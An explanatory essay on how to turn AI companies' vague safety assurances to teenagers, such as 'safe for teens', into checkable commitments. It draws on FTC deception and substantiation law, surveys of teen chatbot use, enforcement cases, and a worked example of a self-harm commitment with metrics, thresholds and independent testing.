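# How to make companies' safety claims about consumer AI products checkable

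## What companies promise about consumer AI, and what it takes to check a promise

Consumer AI products are programs that the public uses directly, such as chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, image generators, and the assistants that social-media companies build into their apps. The companies behind them regularly give assurances, which are public statements that a product is safe or protects its users. Many assurances are too vague for outsiders to check. A commitment is an assurance specific enough that one can state what observation would show it to be broken. Making safety claims checkable consists mostly of turning vague assurances into commitments.

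Many of these assurances are about teenagers, who now commonly use chatbots. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and their parents, in autumn 2025 for the Pew Research Center report *How Teens Use and View AI*. The survey found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots and about three in ten used them daily. Most wanted information or help with schoolwork, but 12% had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

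Newer figures are higher. The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, surveyed 1,211 young people for a census published in October 2026. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from its research and testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 77% of teenagers had at some point used an AI chatbot or companion in their free time, and 47% did so at least weekly. "Ever used" is a looser question than Pew's, so the gap between 64% and 77% is a poor measure of growth. The census also found that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, although the most popular chatbots require users to be 13. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from a survey the previous March, put chatbot use in that age group at 58%. These figures vary a good deal with the wording of the question, but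 all of them include many children whom the companies say they do not serve.

### What the companies have said

Companies give assurances on product pages and in launch posts, interviews, privacy policies, and letters and testimony to legislators. An app store age rating is also an assurance, because a parent who sees "13+" beside an icon will assume that somebody has judged the app fit for a thirteen-year-old.

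OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds, on August 18, 2026, while facing a string of lawsuits over harm to young people (ABC11, *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety*, 2026). In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised "age-appropriate safeguards designed to reduce exposure to content that may be harmful". It said these safeguards address areas including self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content. OpenAI also said that the product would remind teenagers to take breaks, that parents who linked their accounts could set quiet hours, and that OpenAI would notify them in a limited set of high-risk situations. Under OpenAI's rules for users below 18, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that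 it has feelings.

OpenAI said that four "commitments" had guided this work, the first of which was to "put teen safety first". This is not a commitment in the sense defined above, because it is hard to think of an observation that would show OpenAI had broken it.

OpenAI's spoken promise went further than its written one. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026) quoted Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, as saying the company was making sure that teenagers are "not exposed to material that they shouldn't be exposed to". A company can keep a promise to reduce exposure even if many bad conversations occur, as long as there would have been more without the safeguards. One bad conversation should be enough to break a promise of no exposure, but the word "shouldn't" lets OpenAI decide afterwards which material counted.

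Meta, the owner of Instagram and WhatsApp, made similar statements in October 2025. Parents would not be able to switch off its AI assistant, but Meta said the assistant would come with "default, age-appropriate protections in place to help keep teens safe" (Fortune, 2025). The same week, Meta said its AI products should not give teenagers answers that "would feel out of place in a PG-13 movie", as quoted in Quartz's *Instagram will let parents block their kids from talking to 'AI characters'*. PG-13 is the American film rating that warns parents some material may not suit children under 13. This standard at least comes from outside Meta, but film raters judge a finished film, and a chatbot conversation has no finished version for them to review.

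### What a checker needs

A statement is falsifiable if someone can say beforehand what observation would contradict it. "Safe for your child" on a car seat's box means little on its own, but every child car seat sold in the United States must also meet Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 213. In the standard's frontal crash test, a laboratory straps a child-sized dummy into the seat and simulates a crash at about 30 miles an hour on a sled. The dummy's head may not travel past a set distance, and its chest may not undergo more than 60 times the acceleration of gravity for more than three thousandths of a second in total. A seat that exceeds either limit fails. Passing does not guarantee that the seat will protect every child in every crash, but the test gives outsiders a way to show that a maker's claim to meet the standard is false.

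Some claims against AI companies are easy to check. In May 2026, Pennsylvania announced a suit against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions. According to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the state alleged that a chatbot was falsely labelled as a licensed mental-health professional, which anyone can check by looking up the licence.

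A claim that a chatbot is "safe" is hard to check. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "safe for teens". A tester opens an account as a 14-year-old, talks about dieting for a while and gets a plan for eating 600 calories a day. The company could respond that the tester used last month's version, or that the system never recognised the account as a teenager's. It could say that one bad conversation among millions doesn't make the product unsafe. It could also say that the tester goaded the chatbot, and no one else could repeat the exchange to find out. If all of these responses failed, the company could still apologise, adjust the product and keep advertising it as "safe for teens".

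Those replies work because the slogan leaves things out. To close them off, a checker needs five things.

1. The exact product and version. A car seat carries a model number and a date of manufacture. A chatbot's name may cover several models at once: Character.AI, for instance, runs accounts belonging to minors on a separate and more conservative model, so a test from an adult account reveals little about what a teenager would see.

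2. The users covered. "Teens" might mean everyone aged 13 to 17, or only those whom the company has identified as such. The difference depends on age assurance, which is any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is under a given age. When Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters, it applied the pause to people who had given a teenage birthday and to self-declared adults whom its software suspected of being younger, as it explained in Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025). A 15-year-old who lies about her age and fools the software falls outside that group, and a parent reading the word "teens" would not guess it.

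3. A metric with a threshold. A metric is the quantity that decides whether a commitment has held, with its numerator and denominator stated. The threshold is the value of the metric at which the commitment counts as broken. For the invented chatbot the obvious metric is a failure rate, the share of test conversations in which the product does what the commitment rules out. Without a threshold even a striking number proves less than it seems to, because the company never said what number it would accept.

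4. A test that someone outside the company can run or inspect. Either outsiders can repeat the test themselves, or they can see the questions, the answers and the scoring rules and judge whether the company marked itself fairly.

5. A consequence for failure. The maker of a car seat that fails the federal standard has to notify owners and put the defect right at no charge. A company can write a consequence into its own promise, or the law can impose one. State legislatures have become active here, California among them with Adam's Law, its September 2026 statute on children's use of companion chatbots (those that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over many conversations).

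OpenAI made its promise partly checkable at the August launch. It said the teenage version covers anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 and anyone its system estimates to be under 18. It also announced that its system cards, the documents in which it reports how it tested its models, would now include evaluations on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content for under-18s. Those evaluations are a step towards a metric, but OpenAI did not specify in the launch post what score would count as failing or what would happen if a model failed.

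ITIF, a Washington think tank wary of broad technology regulation, argues that "harm" is subjective and that a legal duty to prevent it would invite frivolous lawsuits. Companies might then overcorrect and cut teenagers off from useful material on mental health or sexuality. This worry is fair, since a chatbot that refuses every mention of self-harm will also refuse a teenager who is asking for help. But it is a weak argument against checkable commitments. If "harm" is too vague for a statute, "safe" is also too vague for an advertisement to parents, and the solution to both problems is to say which outcomes count. ITIF itself wants the industry to develop safety standards like those for other consumer products.

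It would leave much of that work to the companies. Staff of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, who advise the state's legislature, trust companies less, and the disagreement is mostly about who should write the standard. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), they complained that the public knows little about how, or how well, companies' voluntary safeguards work, and that companies have not always followed through on them.

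### Why a chatbot is harder to check than a car seat

A chatbot picks its words by probability, so the same question can get a sound reply one time and a dangerous one the next. JCOTS staff point out that even the developers do not know in advance how it will answer. One clean conversation is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe. If it goes wrong in one conversation out of a hundred, a tester who holds only one has a 99% chance of missing the problem.

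Companies also keep changing their chatbots, and users may never hear about it, so a test result from last year may describe a product that no longer exists. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of Common Sense Media that Meta had repeatedly claimed to have fixed problems the group had found. He said that on September 12, four days before the hearing, the group's testers still got harmful answers from Meta's assistant using accounts set to age 14. If the testers had not recorded the date, Meta could have replied that it fixed the problems after the test.

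Some of the harms people fear from chatbots build up over weeks. JCOTS staff describe a six-month study in which people who began using a chatbot for tasks often moved on to more intimate use, and some ended up dependent or isolated. Safeguards can also weaken as a chat grows. Torney attributed this to the model's limited working memory, because a long exchange can crowd out the safety instructions. A tester who asks only one alarming question will miss this weakening, whatever its cause in a given product. OpenAI's rule against encouraging emotional dependence is especially hard to test because a chatbot could break it over three months without sending a single message that looks wrong on its own.

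The evidence is also private, since the companies hold the full chat logs and outsiders mostly do not. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of the 9- to 17-year-olds who had used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of that group, or roughly one in eighteen young users, had told a trusted adult about the latest occasion. The 17% reflects children's own judgements of what was unsuitable, so it is not a failure rate, but the survey suggests that adults often don't hear about such incidents. Many parents don't know that their children use chatbots at all. In the Pew survey, only about half of parents said their teenager used them, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

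Chatbot testing also has no agreed equivalent of the crash test dummy. A dummy of a given weight represents a child of that weight fairly well, but the American Psychological Association, whose guidance JCOTS staff cite, warns that different adolescents may react to the same content in very different ways. Testers therefore have to choose what kind of teenager to impersonate, and their choice affects the result.

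### Who does the checking

The people who check assurances differ mainly in what they are able to see.

- Regulators can demand documents. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.
- State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, can sue under state consumer-protection law. New Mexico's won a $375 million verdict against Meta for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms.
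- Auditors examine a company's records and procedures from the inside, often at the company's expense.
- Academic researchers run controlled tests, such as a 2025 exercise, described by JCOTS, that put simulated adolescent health crises to 25 consumer chatbots.
- Campaign groups test products and publicise what they find. Common Sense Media (2026) gives its Youth AI Safety Institute the job of setting safety standards as well.
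- Journalists investigate for themselves and examine other people's tests, as the *Washington Post* did with Common Sense Media's work on Meta's assistant.
- Insiders, meaning current and former employees, know what a company measured and did not publish. Several from technology companies have testified to Congress about child safety.

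## Sorting statements that can be false from those that cannot

A checker first collects everything a company has said about safety, from the app store listing to an executive's remarks on television. Companies rewrite product pages without notice, so the checker keeps the exact words, the date and a copy of the page or clip. The checker then separates the statements that some observation could contradict from those that none could.

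US advertising law is useful for sorting these statements because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the courts have spent decades arguing over which of a seller's statements are factual claims. A statement too vague to count as a factual claim in law will usually be too vague to test. However, some statements that the law treats as factual still fall short of a commitment, for instance because they set no threshold.

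### How the FTC decides that an advertisement is deceptive

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive practices without defining them. The FTC (1983) explained how it interprets the ban in its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to a congressional committee, and still uses that interpretation. The agency asks what the company represented, how a reasonable consumer would understand it, and whether it would matter to that consumer's choice.

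A claim can be express or implied. An express claim states its meaning directly, as "Blocks self-harm content" does. Readers infer an implied claim from the words and their context. The Listerine label, for example, had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line mentioning colds and sore throats. The FTC held that this placement implied to buyers that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. If the implied meaning isn't plain from the advertisement, the FTC looks for outside evidence, such as a survey or a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took it to mean. The FTC has to prove only that the advertisement was likely to mislead, not that it misled anyone.

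The FTC then reads the claim as a reasonable member of its audience would. Advertisers aren't liable for every odd misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would read the claim. A chatbot for teenagers has two audiences, because the teenager uses it and a parent may decide whether to allow it.

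The test is the net impression of the whole advertisement, or, in one court's words, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Small print may not correct a misleading headline. If the invented chatbot's page has "safe for teens" in large type above a picture of a girl doing her homework, a warning in the terms of service that some replies may be unsuitable probably won't help the company much.

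Lastly, the claim has to be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, as are claims that significantly involve health or safety. A company that advertised its chatbot's safety to parents would struggle to argue that the claim was unlikely to affect their choices.

A company's usual defense is that its claim is puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. The FTC generally doesn't act against puffery, honest opinions, or subjective claims about things like taste. But whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on its context. One seller called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody takes "miracle" literally. The FTC disagreed because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna and made them more believable.

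### The evidence has to come first

An advertiser can break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. The rule comes from a 1972 FTC decision about a Pfizer sunburn treatment. According to the law firm Davis+Gilbert, Pfizer had advertised that the product would anaesthetise nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint but used the case to announce that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for a claim before they make it. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note, stresses that this warning applied whether or not the product worked as advertised. The reasoning is that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies that they have grounds for it, so a seller who is guessing misleads the buyer about those grounds even if the guess is right.

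This evidence is called substantiation. The FTC (1984) restated the rule in a policy statement. If an advertisement cites support for a claim, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much support. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on six factors from the *Pfizer* decision, which apply to the invented chatbot roughly as follows.

- The type of claim. This one concerns safety, where the FTC has said it requires "scrupulous accuracy".
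- The product. Teenagers often use chatbots alone, and a parent can't judge from a few minutes' trial how the chatbot will behave in a conversation at midnight.
- The consequences of a false claim. A child in crisis might get instructions for self-harm.
- The benefits of a truthful claim. Parents could choose a safer product, which is a reason not to demand so much proof that honest companies keep quiet.
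- The cost of getting the evidence. A company can run thousands of scripted conversations through its own chatbot fairly cheaply. Studying whether teenagers become dependent on it over six months costs a good deal more.
- The amount of evidence that experts consider reasonable. For chatbots and teenagers, experts have not settled this.

The first three factors are reasons to require strong evidence, and so is the cost when conversations are short. The last factor is the problem. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reviewed the state of AI benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They concluded that many benchmarks have persistent flaws in measuring what they are supposed to measure, and that the field isn't ready for the government to make companies publish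 results. But they thought benchmarks could already help to back up claims that developers choose to make, which is the use that matters here.

Under the timing rule, if a company advertises in August that its chatbot "blocks 99% of self-harm content" and first tests this in October, it broke the law in August, even if the October result is 99.4%. In practice the FTC is more lenient. It may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, whether the earlier evidence was good enough, and how broad an order should be. The FTC has said that suing over a claim since proved true would often be inappropriate.

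The rule is of limited use to outsiders because the FTC asks companies for their evidence privately and rarely announces such an investigation before finishing it. Parents and researchers have no power to demand the evidence, but they can ask the company what it held on the day it published the claim. A company that tested properly should be able to produce a dated report. If it refuses, a checker should record the claim as unsupported, not as false.

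### The closest cases

The FTC has used these rules against several companies that advertised what their AI could do. The case most relevant to a teenage chatbot is the one against NGL Labs, whose anonymous messaging app was popular with teenagers. NGL said it used "world class AI content moderation" to filter out cyberbullying and other harmful messages. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office alleged that this was false and that NGL had marketed the app to children and teenagers while knowing about the bullying. They also accused NGL of sending users fake messages to sell them subscriptions. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to under-18s, with an age check to keep them out. The order also barred it from misrepresenting what its AI could filter. "World class" alone would probably pass as puffery, but people can test the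 claim that software filters out bullying by sending bullying messages.

Evolv Technologies sells AI-powered security scanners, many of them to schools. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items such as phones and water bottles. According to the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about the scanners' accuracy and false alarms, and required it to let certain schools cancel their contracts. Chatbot filters involve the same trade-off between missing harmful content and refusing harmless requests, so a company that advertises only the share of harmful content blocked leaves out how often its filter refuses harmless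 requests.

The clearest comparison of a claim with a measurement is in the FTC's case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Mufarrige (2026), director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, described the case in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*. Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. On other text, the tool was right just 53.2% of the time in testing, which Mufarrige called no better than a coin flip. The final order, from August 2025, requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence, tell customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

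Workado's problem was partly that a tool can do well on academic essays and still fail on the blog posts its buyers care about. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by testing its filter on blunt requests typed by adults and then advertising the score to parents, whose teenagers may use slang, hint, or present the question as homework.

All three companies settled, so no court ruled on what their advertisements meant. The cases are better evidence of what the FTC thinks it can challenge than of what a judge would accept. Still, in each case it challenged a claim about what the product did and did not challenge any statements about the company's good intentions.

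### Six sentences about one chatbot

Six sentences that the invented company might put on its website show how the sorting works.

| Sentence | Likely treatment | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| "We care about teens" | Puffery | Nothing, in practice |
| "Designed with teenagers in mind" | Close to puffery, but with an implied claim about the design work | That someone made design decisions for teenagers before launch |
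| "Safe for teens" | Disputed | Depends on what parents take it to mean |
| "Tested by child-safety experts" | Factual claim about evidence | Who tested it, what they tested, when, and what they found |
| "Never gives under-18s instructions for self-harm" | Factual claim with no exceptions | Strong evidence for "never", which one bad conversation would defeat |
| "Blocks 99% of self-harm content" | Factual claim with a number | A test that predates the claim, used realistic content and reached 99% |

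The FTC could in theory challenge the statement "We care about teens," because it can challenge an opinion that the speaker doesn't honestly hold. The agency would need evidence such as an email in which executives admitted that they didn't care. OpenAI's promise to "put teen safety first" belongs in the same category. Its phrase "designed to reduce exposure" conveys more, since a reader will probably assume that the safeguards work, and OpenAI would need evidence that they do.

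The sentence about experts could be literally true even if two psychologists tried the chatbot for an afternoon and sent back a list of serious problems. But most parents would assume that the experts were satisfied, and under the net-impression rule the company would have to support that implied claim as well.

The "never" sentence is the easiest to disprove, if the tester can show that the offending conversation is genuine and that the account counted as under 18. The company can't prove "never" with any number of clean test conversations, so a cautious lawyer would probably remove the word.

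The sentence with a number leaves out what the 99% is a percentage of, even though it looks the most exact. The company might mean 99% of the requests in its own test set, or 99% of the harmful messages its software detected, which excludes any it missed. Even if the figure is true of single requests, a parent may read too much safety into it. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, a teenager who tries ten times in an evening has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, of succeeding at least once.

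### Whether "safe" is puffery

"Safe for teens" is the difficult row in the table because a company could argue that the phrase is puffery. The argument would be that nobody thinks any product is perfectly safe, so a reasonable parent won't read the slogan as a guarantee, and it is hard to say what else it claims. The *Pfizer* decision recognised advertising themes for which neither the FTC nor consumers would expect documentation. Sayyed (2026), a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, made a similar case about AI taglines in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*. He gave "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" as examples of aspirational language that can't be false, and argued that treating such lines as binding promises would invert the puffery doctrine.

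He did not include "safe" among his examples, though, and he listed safety with the product characteristics that the FTC may properly presume matter to buyers. "Thinking partner" is a metaphor, but people who ask whether a toy or a medicine is safe expect an answer.

The FTC also has a precedent from the early 1970s, when it challenged a Firestone advertisement that said buyers got "a safe tire" whatever they paid. The agency held that consumers would take this to mean the tires were free of defects. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1973, relying partly on a survey in which about 15% of consumers read the advertisement that way. The precedent isn't a perfect match, because the advertisement also described Firestone's inspections, which gave "safe" something to refer to. But chatbot companies do much the same when they put "safe" above a list of safeguards.

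Even some of the FTC's critics treat the word "safe" as meaningful. The three digital-rights groups compared Anthropic's description of Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure" with xAI's marketing of its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered". They wrote that these "are not the same promise" and that consumers choose between products accordingly. If that is right, at least some buyers rely on the word "safe".

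On balance, the case for treating the phrase as a factual claim looks stronger, at least for the full wording "safe for teens", because it names a group of users and addresses a question parents have. Most parents would probably take it to mean, at a minimum, that the chatbot won't coach a 14-year-old in self-harm or start a sexual conversation with her. A copy test could settle whether they do, and the FTC would need only a significant minority to read it that way. The case is weaker when "safe" appears on its own in a list of adjectives.

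But that would decide only whether the slogan can be deceptive, not how many failures make it false. Lawyers would have to argue about the number afterwards, using surveys and expert witnesses. The New Mexico verdict against Meta shows that broad safety assurances can fail in court, but a trial is a slow and expensive way to find out what a company meant.

### Where the FTC stands now

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they check that their chatbots are safe for young people. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta Platforms and its subsidiary Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC said it wanted to know what the companies had done, if anything, to evaluate their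 chatbots as companions, limit harm to children and teenagers, and warn users and parents about the risks.

The answers could show which safety claims companies had evidence for when they made them. In March 2026 Mufarrige said the study was still under way, and the FTC does not appear to have published any findings since. For now, outsiders can see the questions in the orders, which are sensible, but not the data the companies were asked for.

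In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for a review of FTC orders and for changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews in bulk. Mufarrige said the FTC had originally condemned a tool because others might misuse it, without alleging that Rytr had given anyone deceptive marketing material or had reason to know of a customer's illegal use.

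The retreat therefore concerned liability for what customers might do with a product. The FTC has kept bringing cases about what companies say their own products can do. It finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan came out, and Mufarrige said the case was good for innovation because people adopt new technology more readily when they can trust what sellers tell them.

The FTC's latest and most disputed step concerns accuracy. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company may deceive consumers if it steers a chatbot's answers towards undisclosed ideological goals. It approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026). President Trump had ordered such a statement the previous December, in an executive order that objected to state laws requiring changes to AI models' "truthful outputs". BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's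 client guide, notes that policy statements are normally the least binding form of agency guidance. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing as evidence that they have promised the best answer they can give within technical limits. Under the FTC's theory, a company that quietly trains a model to do something else may have broken that promise, but ordinary mistakes don't count as breaking it. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) notes that a company could avoid liability by describing its model's aims truthfully, if the disclosure is prominent enough to change what users expect.

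Critics object that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by policing speech. The digital-rights groups argue that at every stage of building a chatbot, developers make choices about what it should say, and that there is no neutral version to return to. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social-media platforms' choices about which posts to display are protected expression, and the groups say the same reasoning covers developers' choices. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to either be more accurate or print a warning about their ideology. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because doing so would have meant judging the news itself.

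Sayyed concedes that the Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's design choices get the same protection as a platform's. His narrower complaint is that the proposal is inconsistent. It exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, yet an undisclosed safety filter also steers users away from what they asked for. The exemption might not cover a filter that waters down advice on extreme dieting in a chatbot for teenagers, because such advice is mostly lawful speech. However, the FTC accepts that consumers expect AI systems to balance several aims, and a company that sells a version for teenagers and describes its filters openly should have little to fear.

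The objection is much weaker against ordinary cases about safety claims. The digital-rights groups agree that the FTC may act against false statements about a product, and they cite its cases against Workado, Evolv and DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", as proper uses of that power. A company accused of falsely advertising its chatbot as "safe for teens" could still raise the objection, because the FTC would have to decide for itself which of the chatbot's replies were unsafe. If the company had instead advertised that the chatbot never gives under-18s instructions for self-harm, the FTC would only have to compare the replies with that claim.

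Reporting from autumn 2026 suggests the FTC is now looking at safety more broadly. On September 30 ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) cited a source who said the agency had begun a wide investigation of AI systems. In October the agency subpoenaed both companies over safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). These subpoenas arose from concern about the most advanced AI models, whereas the orders of September 2025 went to companies with chatbots that children use as companions.

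## Turning a vague assurance into a specific commitment

A company that advertises its chatbot as "safe for teens" can define the phrase before any lawsuit by stating what the chatbot will not do and how many lapses would make the claim false. It first has to divide the claim into separate topics, because no single test covers everything a parent might mean by "safe". For the invented chatbot, five topics cover most of those meanings.

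| Topic | What the company rules out | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Encouraging or assisting self-harm | Share of test conversations in which the chatbot does so |
| Sexual content | Sexual or romantic exchanges with under-18s | Share of test conversations that contain one |
| Emotional dependence | Claiming to have feelings, or pressing a user to stay who wants to leave | Share of simulated relationships, each several weeks long, in which the chatbot does either |
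| Age detection | Treating a teenager as an adult | Share of teenagers who give an adult birthday and still have an adult account after a week's use |
| Parental controls | Ignoring a parent's settings | Share of attempts to chat during quiet hours that succeed |

Each row becomes a commitment once the company adds a threshold and some further details, and some thresholds should be stricter than others. Quiet hours depend on ordinary software, so almost any failure is a defect. Age detection will always make mistakes, and a system that identifies more teenagers will usually mistake more adults for teenagers, so the company should publish both error rates. The metric for emotional dependence is the weakest of the five because it counts what the chatbot says rather than what happens to the user.

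### The self-harm commitment in full

Written out, the commitment on self-harm might read as follows.

> On accounts that the company treats as under 18, version X of the chatbot encourages or assists self-harm in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations. An outside tester will show this at 95% confidence before the company releases each substantial modification.

Those two sentences could go on a product page. The company also needs a longer document to support them, with ten fields that expand on the five things a checker needs.

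| Field | Entry for the self-harm commitment |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Version X, meaning a named model plus the filters and instructions the company runs with it |
| Users covered | Every account the company treats as under 18, whether the user gave that age or the company's software estimated it |
| Conditions of use | Conversations in English that touch on self-harm, at default settings, from 1 to 100 messages long, including hints, slang and requests presented as fiction or homework |
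| Behaviour ruled out | Urging self-harm, explaining how to do it, or helping to hide it. The chatbot may give general facts and advice on getting help |
| Metric | Failure rate: test conversations with at least one such reply, divided by all test conversations |
| Threshold | 1 in 1,000. The commitment counts as broken if the tester cannot show a lower rate at 95% confidence |
| Who tests, and when | A tester with no other business with the company, before the release of each substantial modification |
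| What the company publishes | The tester's name, the dates, the scoring rules, the numbers of conversations and failures, and a sample of transcripts |
| What happens on failure | The company holds the modification back. If a released version fails, the company withdraws the claim and tells parents who have linked their accounts |
| How the commitment may change | 60 days' public notice, with the old and new wording side by side and the reason for the change |

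The word "show" puts the burden of proof on the company. At 95% confidence, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. Meeting that standard takes about 3,000 conversations even if none of them fails, so 200 conversations without a failure would not be enough. Under looser wording, such as "testing found no more than 1 in 1,000 failures", the company could pass by testing very little.

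The behaviour field is the hardest to write. Suppose a 15-year-old asks for a poem about cutting herself, and the chatbot writes a sad one that neither recommends self-harm nor discourages it. Reasonable people will score that reply differently. The company should publish worked examples of borderline replies and have two people score each conversation separately. If the scorers disagree about 1 conversation in 50, whether the product meets a threshold of 1 in 1,000 depends mostly on who did the scoring.

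If the commitment specifies the conditions of use, the company can't dismiss a failed test by saying that the tester goaded the chatbot. A company may fairly exclude some elaborate attempts to defeat its filters, but it has to list them before the test. It also has to define "substantial modification", perhaps as any change to the model, the filters or the instructions that affects under-18 accounts. Otherwise it could avoid retesting by calling every update minor.

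Nobody has shown that 1 in 1,000 is the right number, and some parents will find it far too high. But unlike "safe for teens", it is specific enough for parents to dispute and for a competitor to offer a lower number.

### How every commitment can hold while teenagers come to harm

A commitment covers only the harms written into it. In October 2026 Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". According to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a case for a federal duty of care by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the chatbot had failed to reliably point teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional in conversations involving suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and impaired reality. The invented chatbot could have the same fault without breaching the self-harm commitment, because leaving out a hotline number neither encourages nor assists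 self-harm.

The company could also commit to the chatbot recommending help in at least 95% of test conversations in which a user describes being in danger. This would make it harder to pass the first test by refusing to discuss self-harm at all. But someone still has to notice each gap like this, and at present outside testers often do so after launch.

A low failure rate can still mean many incidents. If teenagers had 200,000 conversations of the tested kind in a month and the chatbot failed in 1 of every 2,000, the company would be well within its threshold, but the chatbot would have encouraged or assisted self-harm about 100 times. Real conversations will differ from test conversations, so the true number could be higher or lower.

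Harm can also occur without breaking any of the commitments. A lonely 14-year-old might talk to the chatbot for four hours every night, give up her friends and sleep badly, without the chatbot claiming to have feelings or asking her to stay. Her parents may never have turned on quiet hours. If the software mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, he counts as only one miss in the age-detection figure, whatever the chatbot tells him.

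For these reasons, a company that has met all five commitments still hasn't shown that its chatbot is "safe for teens". It should advertise the commitments instead of the slogan.

### What happened to the promises governments collected

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly persuaded AI companies to sign voluntary promises. Most concern catastrophic misuse of the most advanced models, and few deal with teenagers. They are still good evidence on how to word a checkable promise, because researchers have tried to check whether the companies kept them.

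The White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that they didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. The commitments gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them, so the team broke them into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers answered each question separately for each company, using only material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the full team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues identify the commitments' ambiguity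 as a core source of the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, though many earned those points automatically because they make no such products. The eight that do averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 scored zero.

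These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. A company might guard its weights well but not say how, partly for security reasons. With one exception, the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. When Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that companies had followed only half of their White House commitments, it claimed more than a score like this can support. But nobody outside the companies can say what the true figure is, which is a fault in how the White House and the companies wrote the commitments.

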